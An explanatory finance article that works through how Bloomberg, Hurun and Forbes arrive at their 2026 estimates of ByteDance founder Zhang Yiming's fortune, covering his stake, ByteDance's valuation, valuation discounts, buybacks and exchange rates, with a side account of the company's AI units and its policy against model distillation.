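# ByteDance's 2026 valuation and the AI businesses behind Zhang Yiming's wealth

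## What is ByteDance, and how much of it does Zhang Yiming own?

On 16 September 2026, Bloomberg's billionaires index ranked Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, as the richest person in Asia. It put his fortune at $105.5 billion, just ahead of the Indian industrialist Gautam Adani's $104.8 billion (Burleigh, 2026, *Billionaire TikTok founder is now the richest person in all of Asia*).

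Zhang's fortune rests on a stake of about 21% in ByteDance, best known as the owner of the video app TikTok. ByteDance is a private company, so the stake has no daily market price, and every figure for his wealth is an estimate based on other estimates.

### From a news app to AI

Zhang, 43, comes from Longyan in southern China and studied at Nankai University in Tianjin, where Liang Rubo was his roommate. He worked briefly for Microsoft and started a property-search service in 2009. In 2012 he and Liang founded ByteDance. Its first hit was a joke-sharing app that Beijing's censors later shut down, according to an April 2021 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral.

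ByteDance built its success on Toutiao ("headlines"), a news app that gathers articles and videos from hundreds of outlets. Instead of editors, it used software that learned each reader's interests and assembled a personal feed. Most venture capital firms turned ByteDance down, partly because even Google had struggled with news apps and partly because Zhang refused to ally with Baidu, Tencent or Alibaba, the three companies that then dominated the Chinese internet. That account comes from *틱톡, 그게 되겠어?” 비웃음 딛고 기업가치 매년 2배씩 불린 남자* (2026), a profile in the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제. The American trading firm Susquehanna International Group did invest, when Toutiao was still a drawing on napkins.

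ByteDance then applied the same kind of recommendation software to short videos, with Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. TikTok launched in May 2017 and has more than a billion users. In 2024, the US Congress passed a law to force a sale of the app's US business. In December 2025, ByteDance agreed to hold 19.9% of a new joint venture overseeing TikTok's US operations, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*.

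Machine learning has been at the centre of ByteDance's business since 2012, but reporters who credit "AI" with Zhang's recent gains mostly mean newer products. Doubao is both a chatbot for Chinese consumers and the family of language models behind it. Volcano Engine is a cloud computing business that sells other companies access to ByteDance's models. Seedance generates video. A department called Seed does the research for all this. ByteDance set it up in early 2023 after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

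### A founder without a title

Zhang announced in May 2021 that he would hand over the role of chief executive to Liang, and did so that November. Feng and Qu reported at the time, in *Who Zhang Yiming is and how he grew ByteDance and TikTok*, that the stated purpose was to free him for long-term strategy. Zhang also told employees that he was not very social and preferred being online, reading, listening to music and thinking about the future, according to Devadasan (2026) in *TikTok billionaire Zhang Yiming overtakes Gautam Adani to become Asia's richest person*.

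Two ByteDance investors gave The Information a less personal explanation. Chinese regulators were then pursuing the country's largest technology companies and their founders, and a chief executive on the way to becoming China's richest person would have been an obvious target. Both explanations could be true, but the timing fits the second because the authorities had just fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion.

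In late 2021, after Zhang had left the job, Osawa reported in *Zhang Yiming Still Oversees ByteDance, Despite Stepping Back* that he was as active inside the company as ever, despite having no management title or board seat. The formal position had not changed by March 2025, when Osawa and Huang (2025) listed Liang as both chief executive and chair.

The best evidence of Zhang's part in AI decisions concerns distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger existing one. Distillation saves much time and computing power. At a meeting of the whole Seed team in July 2026, Zhang backed other managers who had explained why ByteDance would not use it to catch up with rivals. He said ByteDance should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, which he did not specify. Two employees described the meeting to The Information, and 杨 (2026) relayed its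 report in Chinese in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*. Employees also named the refusal to distil as one reason ByteDance's language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, traced the policy to an order that Zhang reportedly gave in 2023.

Liang took the same position at an all-staff meeting on 6 August 2026. He told employees to accept a short-term lag and denied that outside pressure was behind the policy, according to *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Seed also enforces the policy technically, by monitoring for unusual calls to other companies' models and filtering the open-source data it trains on.

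How much time Zhang spends on this is harder to establish. Kathy Xu, who founded the investment firm Capital Today, said on a podcast that he gives half of it to Seed. 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* starts from that remark. Xu was urging another founder to spend less time on management and more on technology, and she used Zhang as an example, so the 50% is best read as an investor's impression. Zhang had seldom spoken at Seed's meetings before July, and Seed's head of foundational research, Wu Yonghui, was hired in 2025 to report, officially, to Liang. Still, Zhang seems able to hold ByteDance to a policy that sets it back in the model race, even though he holds no office, because of his shares.

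### Who owns the company

The firmest figures come from ByteDance itself. In May 2024 TikTok and ByteDance sued to overturn the American divestment law, and in TikTok's *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* they set out who owns the parent company, ByteDance Ltd., which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands:

| Owner | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Global institutional investors, such as BlackRock, General Atlantic and Susquehanna | 58% |
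| The founder | 21% |
| Employees, including about 7,000 Americans | 21% |

The list, headed by American investors, helped the companies argue that TikTok is not under Chinese control. But they submitted it to a federal court, where inventing numbers would be risky. In a later filing, TikTok's *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), they added that the Chinese government has no direct or indirect stake in ByteDance Ltd. That statement covers only the Cayman parent. A state-owned fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and a government official joined the subsidiary's board.

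Zhang's stake also differs between the parent and the Chinese companies. China restricts who may invest in internet firms, so Zhang personally controls most of the shares of the Chinese-registered company, while foreign investors hold theirs through entities in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, as The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020) showed from corporate records. Anyone reading only the Chinese register would therefore greatly overstate his share of the group. The 21% stake that counts towards his wealth is in the Cayman parent.

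There is no public list of ByteDance's shareholders, and most other figures for its ownership are estimates or come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in April 2021 that Zhang owned "about a quarter", and a month later The Information put his stake at "more than 20%". The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times breakdown for November 2021 in which global investors held 60% and employees 20%, which leaves roughly 20% for the founders. TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that Zhang held around 20%, and the petition a year later put it at 21%.

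Zhang's stake appears to have fallen from a quarter to about a fifth. Dilution, which the petition mentions in general terms, is the most likely cause. ByteDance raised money by issuing new shares, and each issue reduced the fraction that existing holders owned. If someone owns 25 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 19 more to other people, that person's stake falls from 25% to 21% without any sale. The actual fall may also be smaller than it appears, because the "quarter" was a rounded outside estimate that no filing supports. A large sale by Zhang seems less likely, since Fortune's *TikTok's lawsuit against the U.S. reveals billionaire ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming* (2024) took the petition as a sign that he had kept his shares over the previous year.

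Zhang's super-voting shares carry more votes each than ordinary shares, and investors and former executives told The Information that these shares give him effective control of ByteDance. GDELT Cloud's profile page *Zhang Yiming* cites Reuters for a figure of more than 50% of the votes. The petition does not give the number of votes per share, but four would be enough for a narrow majority. If Zhang's 21% carried four votes a share and everyone else's 79% carried one, he would have 84 votes out of 163. His outside investors have had seats on the board, among them the heads of General Atlantic and the investment firm Coatue. Zhang has no seat, but he hardly needs one with a majority of the votes.

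### How an unlisted company gets a price

A company's *valuation* is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A stock exchange updates a listed company's share price every few seconds. ByteDance is not listed, so anyone valuing it has to find a share price elsewhere, usually from one of four sources.

A funding round is the traditional way to value a private company. The company sells new shares to investors to raise money, and the price they agree on sets a valuation for the whole company. That valuation can become outdated, because a company that no longer needs cash may go years without a round. The price may also overstate the worth of an ordinary share, because new investors often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders lack.

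In a *secondary sale*, one investor sells existing shares to another, and ByteDance gets none of the money. A buyer actually paid the price, but it can come from a small sale by a seller in a hurry. Reports of these deals also tend to mix completed sales with asking prices.

In a *buyback*, ByteDance offers to buy its own shares from staff or investors at a price it sets, which holders can only accept or decline. Employees with few other ways to sell their shares may well accept less than an outside buyer would pay.

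Another kind of valuation is the *fund mark*, the value an investment fund gives its ByteDance shares in its own accounts. The fund has to set one even in a month when no shares trade, and it does so by looking at recent deals, ByteDance's results and the prices of similar listed companies. Two funds can value the same shares differently. A mark is an informed opinion about a price, not a sale, but it can still change estimates of a shareholder's wealth. Zhang's gain of more than $12 billion, which took him past Adani in September 2026, followed new valuations reported by BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price.

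The methods can produce very different values for the same company at the same time. In spring 2021, ByteDance's valuation from its last funding round was $180 billion. Shares were trading privately at valuations of more than $250 billion, some holders were asking for the equivalent of $350 billion, and the South China Morning Post reported a value approaching $400 billion. One analyst thought that even $250 billion might be "a tough sell".

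### From a valuation to a fortune

Once a wealth tracker has chosen a valuation, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

estimated wealth = stake × valuation × (1 − discount)

The *discount* is a percentage that the tracker takes off for risk or because the shares are hard to sell. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company valued at $500 billion, and the tracker applies a 20% discount. The stake is worth $100 billion before the discount and $80 billion after it, regardless of the founder's voting power.

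In the example, an error of one percentage point in the stake changes the estimate of Zhang's wealth by $4 billion. Removing the discount adds $20 billion, and using a valuation of $900 billion instead of $500 billion adds $64 billion. The stake is also the best documented of the three inputs, so disputes about his wealth are mainly about the valuation and the discount.

Discounts are easy to miss because news reports often leave them out. In May 2024, Fortune put Zhang's 21% stake at "more than $40 billion", citing a buyback that valued ByteDance at $268 billion. At that valuation, 21% would be worth about $56 billion. The article does not explain the gap, which would fit a discount of up to 29%. Three years earlier, Bloomberg had multiplied a quarter by $250 billion and written "more than $60 billion", with no visible discount. ByteDance's valuation rose slightly between the two reports,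 so the apparent one-third fall in Zhang's fortune came from a smaller stake and, it seems, a more cautious method.

All of this wealth is on paper, so Zhang would have to find buyers for his shares before he could spend it. He could sell to another investor, or back to ByteDance if it let him take part in a buyback. A stock-market listing would give him many more potential buyers. ByteDance considered listing some of its businesses in 2021, but the parent company remains private.

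Zhang could not sell his whole stake at the quoted price through any of these routes. At a valuation of $500 billion, 1% of ByteDance is worth $5 billion. That is close to the $5.4 billion that Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese rival, raised in February 2021 in what was then the biggest internet listing since Uber's. Selling many such blocks would probably push the price down, because of the volume and because buyers would wonder what the founder knew. Zhang could also lose control of the company, since super-voting shares commonly lose their extra votes when a founder sells them.

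## How did Bloomberg arrive at a fortune of $105 billion?

The Bloomberg Billionaires Index ranks the world's richest people. Bloomberg updates it at the close of every trading day in New York, according to Scroll.in's *Gautam Adani overtakes Mukesh Ambani to become Asia’s richest man*. To value Zhang's unlisted stake, Bloomberg estimates ByteDance's value, mainly from the values that investment funds assign to their ByteDance holdings. It then takes 21% of that estimate and subtracts a discount, which has been 10% since June 2026.

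News reports of the September ranking gave Zhang's fortune without the valuation behind it. Running the formula backwards recovers that valuation, provided the ByteDance stake is the whole of the fortune:

$105.5 billion ÷ (0.21 × 0.90) ≈ $558 billion

### Whose valuations Bloomberg uses

Bloomberg drew on valuations from five investors for its June revision, according to The National's *TikTok billionaire overtakes Mukesh Ambani as Asia's second richest person* (2026). BlackRock, Fidelity Investments and T. Rowe Price are American fund managers, while General Atlantic and HSG (once the Chinese arm of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital) are private investment firms. For September, Devadasan named only the fund managers, as examples, so Bloomberg may have used other valuations too.

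The mutual fund managers' marks probably deserve more trust than those of a private firm such as General Atlantic. Savers can leave an ordinary mutual fund on any working day, at a price based on the value of its holdings. If the manager overvalues ByteDance, savers who leave take out too much and those who stay bear the loss. If the manager undervalues it, those who leave lose money. Investors in a private firm usually commit their money for years, so a wrong mark hurts fewer people, and a high one helps the firm advertise its returns.

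The source of the private firms' figures is also less clear. The National mentioned their valuations separately and said the firms had given them in May. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Billionaire Zhang Yiming's Net Worth Soars Past Mukesh Ambani's* attributed all five investors' valuations to regulatory filings, which would be unusual for private firms. The five valuations are not independent, since all five investors can see much the same share deals and financial results.

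Neither article gives the individual valuations or explains how Bloomberg combined them. Bloomberg probably used an average, but the choice of method could matter a good deal. If three investors valued ByteDance at $520 billion and two at $600 billion, the average would be $552 billion and the median $520 billion. That difference would change Zhang's estimated fortune by $6 billion, more than eight times his lead over Adani in September.

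The marks are also somewhat old by the time Bloomberg uses them. American mutual funds generally publish their holdings about 60 days after the end of a fiscal quarter. Bloomberg's June revision used filings from late May, which would mostly have valued ByteDance as of the end of March. If Bloomberg followed the same pattern in September, the $558 billion valuation dates from around the end of June.

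As a result, the estimate of Zhang's fortune moves in steps, even though Bloomberg updates the index daily. It was $92.8 billion on 3 June. The September revision added more than $12 billion and brought it to $105.5 billion, so it can't have been above $93.5 billion just beforehand. The estimate was within about 1% of its June level after three months, then rose by 13% when Bloomberg incorporated new valuations. ByteDance's business presumably changed more gradually.

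### Does the fortune include anything besides ByteDance?

The $558 billion valuation would be too high if Bloomberg also credited Zhang with cash, property or other investments. Figures from March 2025 offer a way to check, because that time the valuation was public. Asia Business Daily's *Zhang Yiming's Net Worth Reaches About $84 Billion* reported that Bloomberg had revalued ByteDance at $365 billion, and that Zhang's fortune had risen by more than $10 billion as a result, to $57.5 billion. (The $84 billion in the headline appears to be a mistranslation of 84 trillion Korean won.) Bloomberg was then applying a 25% discount:

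$365 billion × 0.21 × 0.75 = $57.5 billion

The stake accounts for the entire estimate, to the nearest $100 million. Zhang must own other assets, but Bloomberg seems either to have left them out or to have offset them against taxes and debts. The match could be partly coincidence, because 21% is a rounded figure. A true stake of 20.5% would have been worth $56.1 billion, leaving $1.4 billion of the estimate for other assets.

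The same discount would explain Fortune's low figure of "more than $40 billion" in May 2024. At the $268 billion buyback valuation, a 21% stake is worth about $56 billion, and a discount of a quarter reduces that to $42 billion.

For September, a stake between 20.5% and 21.5% implies a valuation between $545 billion and $572 billion. Every $1 billion of other assets in the estimate would lower the implied valuation by about $5 billion. These errors are small compared with the range of prices that buyers have paid for ByteDance shares.

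| Date | Zhang's fortune | Discount | Valuation of ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $57.5 billion | 25% | $365 billion (reported) |
| 3 June 2026 | $92.8 billion | 10% | about $491 billion (implied) |
| 16 September 2026 | $105.5 billion | 10% | about $558 billion (implied) |

Between March 2025 and September 2026, Zhang's fortune grew by 83% and ByteDance's valuation by 53%. The difference comes entirely from the smaller discount. With a 25% discount, his fortune in September would have been $88 billion.

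Most reports also compare Zhang's fortune with its level in March 2019, when Bloomberg began tracking it and put it at $13 billion. It has grown roughly eightfold since then, or by about 32% a year. It is harder to say how much of that came from growth in ByteDance's value, because the reports do not give the stake or discount Bloomberg used in 2019.

### The discount and the June jump

Bloomberg began applying the 25% discount after the US House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Bloomberg cut the discount to 10% on 2 June 2026. The National attributed the cut to ByteDance's completed sale of TikTok's US operations and to the late-May filings, which contained investors' first valuations since the sale. IBTimes UK gave the same date for the cut and described the $24 billion rise as a one-day jump, so the cut was part of that jump.

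With a 10% discount, Zhang's stake counts at 90% of its value instead of 75%. That raises the estimate by a fifth (0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2), even if nothing changes at ByteDance.

It is possible to work out roughly how much of the jump came from the discount. Subtracting $24 billion from $92.8 billion leaves an earlier fortune of about $68.8 billion, which at the old discount implies a valuation of about $437 billion. The new estimate implies $491 billion. Combining each valuation with each discount gives four possible fortunes:

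| | 25% discount | 10% discount |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuation of $437 billion** | $68.8 billion (before) | $82.6 billion |
| **Valuation of $491 billion** | $77.3 billion | $92.8 billion (after) |

The change in the discount accounts for $13.8 billion of the jump if it is applied before the change in valuation and $15.5 billion if it is applied after, roughly 60% of the total either way. The jump took Zhang past Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, who had $86.9 billion. Neither the new discount nor the new valuation would have been enough on its own to put Zhang ahead of him.

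Amy Lin of Capital Securities told The National that the revaluation reflected ByteDance's strong fundamentals and the success of apps such as Doubao. Ke Yan of DZT Research, also quoted there, credited the end of the American threat, which he said had "unlocked the re-rating" of the rest of the company. Ke's explanation better fits the rise in Zhang's fortune, as distinct from ByteDance's valuation, because more than half of the $24 billion came from a change to a discount that Bloomberg had introduced because of that threat, not because of Doubao. Lin could still be right about much of the other $9 billion or $10 billion.

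Bloomberg may also have counted the American risk twice. A fund manager valuing ByteDance in 2025 knew about the threatened ban and had presumably allowed for it in the valuation. Bloomberg then took off another 25% for the same threat. If so, its estimates from March 2024 to June 2026 were too low, and part of the June jump corrected them. The sale would also have raised the estimate twice, because investors could raise their valuations while Bloomberg cut its discount.

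The 25% discount was also large for the risk it was meant to cover. It would fit, for example, a 50% chance of ByteDance losing half its value. The bill concerned one app in one country, and it allowed ByteDance to sell the app and keep the proceeds. But nobody could know in 2024 what price a forced sale would fetch or how Beijing would respond, and Bloomberg may have preferred to be cautious.

The remaining 10% discount seems to have a different purpose. InternetUA's *Засновник TikTok Чжан Імін став найбагатшою людиною Азії* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the September ranking, linked it to the risks of ByteDance's private ownership. But the fund managers own unlisted shares too, and their valuations may already account for those risks. Without any discount, Zhang's fortune in September would have been $117 billion.

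Ke thought ByteDance still looked cheap after the June revision. The implied valuation of $491 billion was just under ten times the roughly $50 billion of profit that The National reported for 2025, a modest price for a growing technology company. If Ke was right, the marks were also too low.

### How Zhang passed Adani

On 3 June, Bloomberg's index showed Zhang at $92.8 billion, while Gautam Adani had $117.4 billion, a lead of $24.6 billion. By mid-September, Zhang had gained $12.7 billion and Adani had lost $12.6 billion, which put Zhang ahead by $0.7 billion.

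Adani's fortune rests largely on the Adani Group's listed companies, whose businesses include ports, power and gas, so share prices can change it a great deal without any revision by Bloomberg. Gulf Today's *Gautam Adani becomes Asia's richest person, surpasses Mukesh Ambani* (2026) reported that he took the top spot in April 2026 with $92.6 billion, after a rise in his companies' shares added about $3.56 billion in one day. Less than seven weeks later, he had gained another $25 billion.

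Adani's fortune rose partly because the US Justice Department dismissed fraud charges against him. The Hitavada's *Adani is richest in Asia* (2026) reports that it had grown by nearly $10 billion between that decision and early June. That figure seems to be from Forbes, which put his total at $89.2 billion, about $28 billion below Bloomberg's figure of a few days earlier. Such estimates involve some guesswork even when share prices are public. The combined market value of six Adani companies was known to be about $191 billion, but the two trackers presumably disagreed about which holdings belong to Adani himself and which debts to subtract.

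InternetUA put Adani's fortune at about $120 billion at some point in June, which would mean he lost about $15 billion. It attributed the fall to a rebalancing by MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, and to a wider sell-off as oil prices and bond yields rose. Many investment funds copy MSCI's indexes, so when it reduces a company's weight in one, those funds have to sell some of the company's shares regardless of how the business is doing.

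Adani lost $4.44 billion on Tuesday 15 September as his companies' shares fell, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਗੌਤਮ ਅਡਾਨੀ ਨੇ 72 ਘੰਟਿਆਂ 'ਚ ਪਲਟੀ ਬਾਜ਼ੀ* (2026). Without that loss, he would have had about $109 billion and stayed ahead of Zhang, despite Zhang's new valuation.

The June cut in the discount, from 25% to 10%, mattered just as much. At 25%, Zhang would have been about $17 billion behind Adani in September. Even at 10%, Adani would have been first if ByteDance had been valued at $554 billion instead of $558 billion, a difference of less than 1%. The 21% figure for Zhang's stake is also rounded and could be off by half a percentage point in either direction, so the estimate was too imprecise to show which of them was richer.

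Hindustan Times' *Gautam Adani no longer richest Asian. This businessman has overtaken him* (2026) ranked Zhang 18th in the world and Adani 20th. Devadasan listed the American billionaire Thomas Peterffy also at about $105 billion.

### The ranking since September

Zhang's lead lasted about two days. Punjabi Jagran reported that a rise in Adani Group shares on Thursday 17 September added $1.22 billion to Adani's fortune and put him back in first place, with $106 billion to Zhang's $105 billion. That same morning, New York time, Burleigh published the article that called Zhang the richest person in Asia.

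Adani's fortune continued to recover, reaching $121 billion by 21 November and making him the world's 16th-richest person, according to Chundawat (2026) in *Adani Surpasses Huang as Billionaire Rankings Shift*. For Zhang to match that at the current discount, Bloomberg would have to value ByteDance at about $640 billion, 15% more than in September.

Other rankings had a different order. *Mukesh Ambani becomes Asia's richest person again, overtakes TikTok owner Zhang Yiming* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Ambani passed Zhang on Forbes's list in early November, with $88.8 billion to Zhang's $84 billion.

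ByteDance's November buyback valued the company at $400 billion, which suggests a lower estimate. Under Bloomberg's formula, that valuation would make Zhang's stake worth $75.6 billion, about $30 billion less than in September. Bloomberg does not appear to have cut its estimate in response.

Bloomberg has some reason to wait before using the buyback price, because ByteDance sets that price itself and both of the 2026 revisions followed valuations by outside investors. Those investors may eventually take the buyback into account, but their next valuations are unlikely to reflect it, because the holdings that funds publish in late November mostly describe the end of September, before the offer. For funds whose quarter ends in December, the first valuations to reflect it would appear around the end of February 2027.

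## How do Hurun and Forbes value the same stake?

Neither Hurun nor Forbes appears to discount Zhang's stake in ByteDance. Hurun's latest estimate of his wealth is 670 billion yuan (about $100 billion), roughly a fifth of the 3.3 trillion yuan at which it values the company. Forbes put his fortune at only $69.3 billion for much of 2026, apparently because it was still using the price of a 2025 buyback.

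### Hurun's 670 billion yuan

The Hurun Research Institute, a Shanghai firm chaired by Rupert Hoogewerf, has ranked China's richest people every year since 1999. It published its 2026 China Rich List on 27 October, using values as of 1 September. Zhang came first with 670 billion yuan, 43% more than a year earlier and a record for China's richest person, according to the Associated Press's *China's rich list topped by $100 billion TikTok AI fortune* (2026). Hoogewerf attributed almost all of the gain to AI.

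In October 2025 Zhang had 470 billion yuan. Zhong Shanshan, founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, ranked first with 530 billion, according to City News Service's *Bottled Water Tycoon Tops China's Richest List* (2025). Zhong's fortune fell to 410 billion in 2026, so Zhang would have taken first place even if his own had not grown.

Hoogewerf valued ByteDance at 3.3 trillion yuan and put Zhang's stake at more than 20%, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Zhang Regains Crown as China's Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026). The fortune is close to a fifth of the valuation:

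670 billion yuan ÷ 3,300 billion yuan = 20.3%

That leaves little room for a discount. The 21% stake that ByteDance reported to a US court would be worth 693 billion yuan at Hurun's valuation, only 3% more than Hurun's total. With Bloomberg's 10% discount, it would be worth 624 billion yuan. Even if Hurun rounded its valuation down from nearly 3.35 trillion yuan, the discount could be at most about 5%.

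Hurun more likely used a 20% stake and no discount. That gives 660 billion yuan and leaves 10 billion, or about $1.5 billion, for everything else Zhang owns. It would also fit Hoogewerf's remark, quoted in Wu Xiaobo Channel's *张一鸣再成首富背后，是中国互联网进入“字节时间”* (2026), that nearly all of the fortune comes from ByteDance.

### Where the 3.3 trillion yuan comes from

According to EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun's 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026), Hurun generally values a private company by multiplying its profit by the *earnings multiple* of listed companies in the same industry. This multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly net profit.

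The result depends heavily on which listed companies Hurun picks for comparison. ByteDance made a profit of roughly $50 billion in 2025, so raising the profit multiple from ten to eleven would add $50 billion to its valuation and about $10 billion to Zhang's fortune. Hurun's valuation of 3.3 trillion yuan is just under ten times the 2025 profit. Hoogewerf compares it with Tencent's slightly lower 3.2 trillion yuan in Securities Times' *胡润百富榜* (2026).

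Hurun may also follow share deals. In October 2025, it estimated Zhang's fortune at about $66 billion, a fifth of the roughly $330 billion valuation at which ByteDance had offered to buy back employees' shares that August. The match could be a coincidence, since valuing ByteDance with listed companies' profit multiples might have led to a similar number.

Hurun had published the 3.3 trillion yuan valuation on 25 June, four months before the rich list came out. It appeared in the Global Unicorn Index, Hurun's ranking of private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. ByteDance's valuation had risen 60% in a year, and only Anthropic and OpenAI ranked higher, according to *China's ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10* (Dou, 2026).

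The index nominally used values from 1 January 2026, but Hurun Research Institute updated those that changed significantly before publication. ByteDance's valuation was probably one of them. Hurun's global rich list put Zhang's wealth at 550 billion yuan as of 15 January, which implies a ByteDance valuation of only 2.75 trillion yuan if his stake is 20%.

So the valuation behind the October list probably reflects ByteDance's value in about June, despite the official date of 1 September. Hurun may have checked it again in September and found no reason to change it. According to Securities Times, Hoogewerf thought Zhang had become even richer between 1 September and publication, but the article gives no amount.

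Hurun cross-checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts. It acknowledges limitations, including that its list may miss or undervalue people whose holdings are hard to identify. That matters less for Zhang, whose main holding is well documented.

### Yuan and dollars

Hurun's two main rich lists, one global and one for China, show Zhang's fortune growing at different rates in yuan and in dollars:

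| Hurun list | Fortune in yuan | Fortune in dollars | Yuan per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, March 2025 | 435 billion | $60 billion | 7.25 |
| China, October 2025 | 470 billion | about $66 billion | 7.14 |
| Global, March 2026 | 550 billion | $79 billion | 6.96 |
| China, October 2026 | 670 billion | $99.7 billion | 6.72 |

The March 2025 figures come from Jing Daily's *ByteDance's Zhang Yiming tops Hurun's China rich list with $60B* (2025). The October 2025 dollar figure uses the exchange rate that Hurun Research Institute applied to the entry threshold for that month's list. Over the whole period, Zhang's fortune grew by 54% in yuan but 66% in dollars because the yuan strengthened.

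News reports can combine a fortune in dollars with a percentage change that Hurun calculates in yuan. The Associated Press gave Zhang's fortune in October 2026 as $100 billion, "up 43%". In dollars, the increase was roughly 51%, from about $66 billion in 2025, not from the $70 billion or so that a 43% rise would imply.

The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Zhang's fortune on the global list had grown 32% to $79 billion, placing him 25th in the world. That increase is in dollars; in yuan it was 26%. Comparing the 32% with the later list's 43%, which is in yuan, would therefore understate how much faster his fortune grew on the later list.

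Finet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news site, pointed out that a weaker dollar inflates the dollar wealth of people whose assets are in other currencies. That applies less directly to Zhang, because investors generally price ByteDance's shares in dollars. If the dollar price stays the same and the yuan strengthens, his stake is worth fewer yuan. Hurun's 43% may therefore understate the increase in what investors were willing to pay.

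Dollar figures for the same amount in yuan also vary with the exchange rate. EconoTimes reports Zhang's 670 billion yuan fortune as $99.7 billion, while Yicai Global reports it as $100.5 billion. Hurun valued ByteDance at 3.3 trillion yuan in both June and October, but gave the dollar value as $485 billion in June and $495 billion in October. At the exchange rate implied by EconoTimes's figure, the valuation is $491 billion.

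### Forbes and the buyback price

In January 2026, Forbes put Zhang's fortune at $69.3 billion. That made him the richest person in China, just ahead of Zhong, who had $68 billion, according to The Standard. Hurun valued Zhang's fortune at $79 billion in its global list the same month.

In notes to its rich lists, Forbes has described a method for private companies much like Hurun's: it estimates their revenue or profit and applies the ratios at which similar listed companies trade. Its figures for Zhang suggest something simpler. Early November's figure, when Mukesh Ambani passed him, was $84 billion. Dividing both by his 21% stake gives two round valuations:

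$69.3 billion ÷ 0.21 = $330 billion

$84 billion ÷ 0.21 = $400 billion

The first roughly equals the valuation in ByteDance's August 2025 buyback, and the second equals the valuation in its November 2026 buyback. Forbes therefore seems to multiply 21% by the latest buyback valuation, with no discount. Two matches don't prove this, but they are unlikely to be a coincidence.

This would also explain why Forbes's estimate hardly moved for months. It put Zhang's fortune at $69.3 billion on 30 January, when he ranked 25th in the world (Minh, 2026, *5 richest billionaires in China, Zhang Yiming leads*). The estimate was the same on 9 June, a week after Bloomberg had raised its own to $92.8 billion, though Zhang now ranked 28th because other people's fortunes had changed (Minh, 2026, *5 richest billionaires in China, TikTok's "father" in top 30 global*). It was still $69.3 billion on 25 July, when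 he ranked 27th (Khương, 2026, *5 richest billionaires in China own more than 251 billion USD*).

ByteDance sets the buyback price itself, and that price can go out of date. A tracker that updates its valuation only after a buyback can fall far behind outside investors' valuations, as Forbes apparently did in the first half of 2026.

Forbes's ranking of Zhang within Asia in September is uncertain. The reports that he had become the region's richest person that month relied on Bloomberg. If Forbes still estimated his fortune at $69.3 billion, he was probably well behind Gautam Adani, whom it had apparently put at $89.2 billion in early June.

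However, Gupta's November article described Ambani as becoming Asia's richest person "again" by overtaking Zhang. This implies that Zhang had recently ranked first on Forbes's list, which would hardly have been possible with $69.3 billion. Forbes must have raised its estimate after 25 July, perhaps to more than $84 billion. If so, the November buyback may have led Forbes to cut its estimate, which could be how Ambani passed Zhang.

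### The three trackers compared

The table shows each tracker's figure closest in date to the September ranking, and the later Forbes figure. The dates come from the trackers or news reports, but the ByteDance valuations may be older.

| Tracker | Date | ByteDance valuation | Stake | Discount | Fortune | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 16 September 2026 | about $558 billion (implied) | 21% | 10% | $105.5 billion | 1st in Asia |
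| Hurun | 1 September 2026 | 3.3 trillion yuan ($491 billion) | about 20% | none visible | $99.7 billion | 1st in China |
| Forbes | 25 July 2026 | about $330 billion (implied) | 21% (assumed) | none (assumed) | $69.3 billion | 27th in the world |
| Forbes | early November 2026 | about $400 billion (implied) | 21% (assumed) | none (assumed) | $84 billion | behind Ambani in Asia |

Bloomberg's total is $5.8 billion higher than Hurun's, but its valuation of ByteDance is $67 billion higher. If Hurun had used Bloomberg's valuation, its estimate of Zhang's fortune would have been about $113 billion. Using Bloomberg's 21% stake as well would have raised it to $117 billion. Bloomberg's 10% discount then brings that down to $105.5 billion. The two totals are close mainly because Bloomberg's larger deduction offsets much of the effect of its higher valuation.

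Timing may explain part of the difference between the valuations. Hurun's $491 billion matches, to the nearest billion, the valuation implied by Bloomberg's 3 June estimate. Rounding makes the match look more precise than it is, but Hurun and Bloomberg probably valued ByteDance similarly in June. Bloomberg adopted newer valuations in September, while Hurun kept its June figure.

Hurun and Forbes agree that Zhang owns about a fifth of ByteDance and that the company is worth roughly half a trillion dollars. At Forbes's July valuation of $330 billion, his whole stake would be worth only $69.3 billion even without a discount, which is too little to give him a fortune of $100 billion.

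The agreement between Hurun and Bloomberg is much weaker evidence that half a trillion dollars is the right valuation for ByteDance. Hurun may well use the same share deals and investor valuations as Bloomberg, in which case an error in those would affect both estimates. The agreement also doesn't show whether a 10% discount is more reasonable than none, since each tracker could have reached about $100 billion with a different combination of valuation and discount.

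Just before Bloomberg's June revision, its estimate of about $68.8 billion was also within $1 billion of Forbes's $69.3 billion, but this agreement was even less meaningful. Bloomberg's figure implied a ByteDance valuation of about $437 billion and a 25% discount, while Forbes's fits a valuation of $330 billion and no discount. After Bloomberg cut its discount and raised its valuation of ByteDance, the two estimates were more than $23 billion apart.

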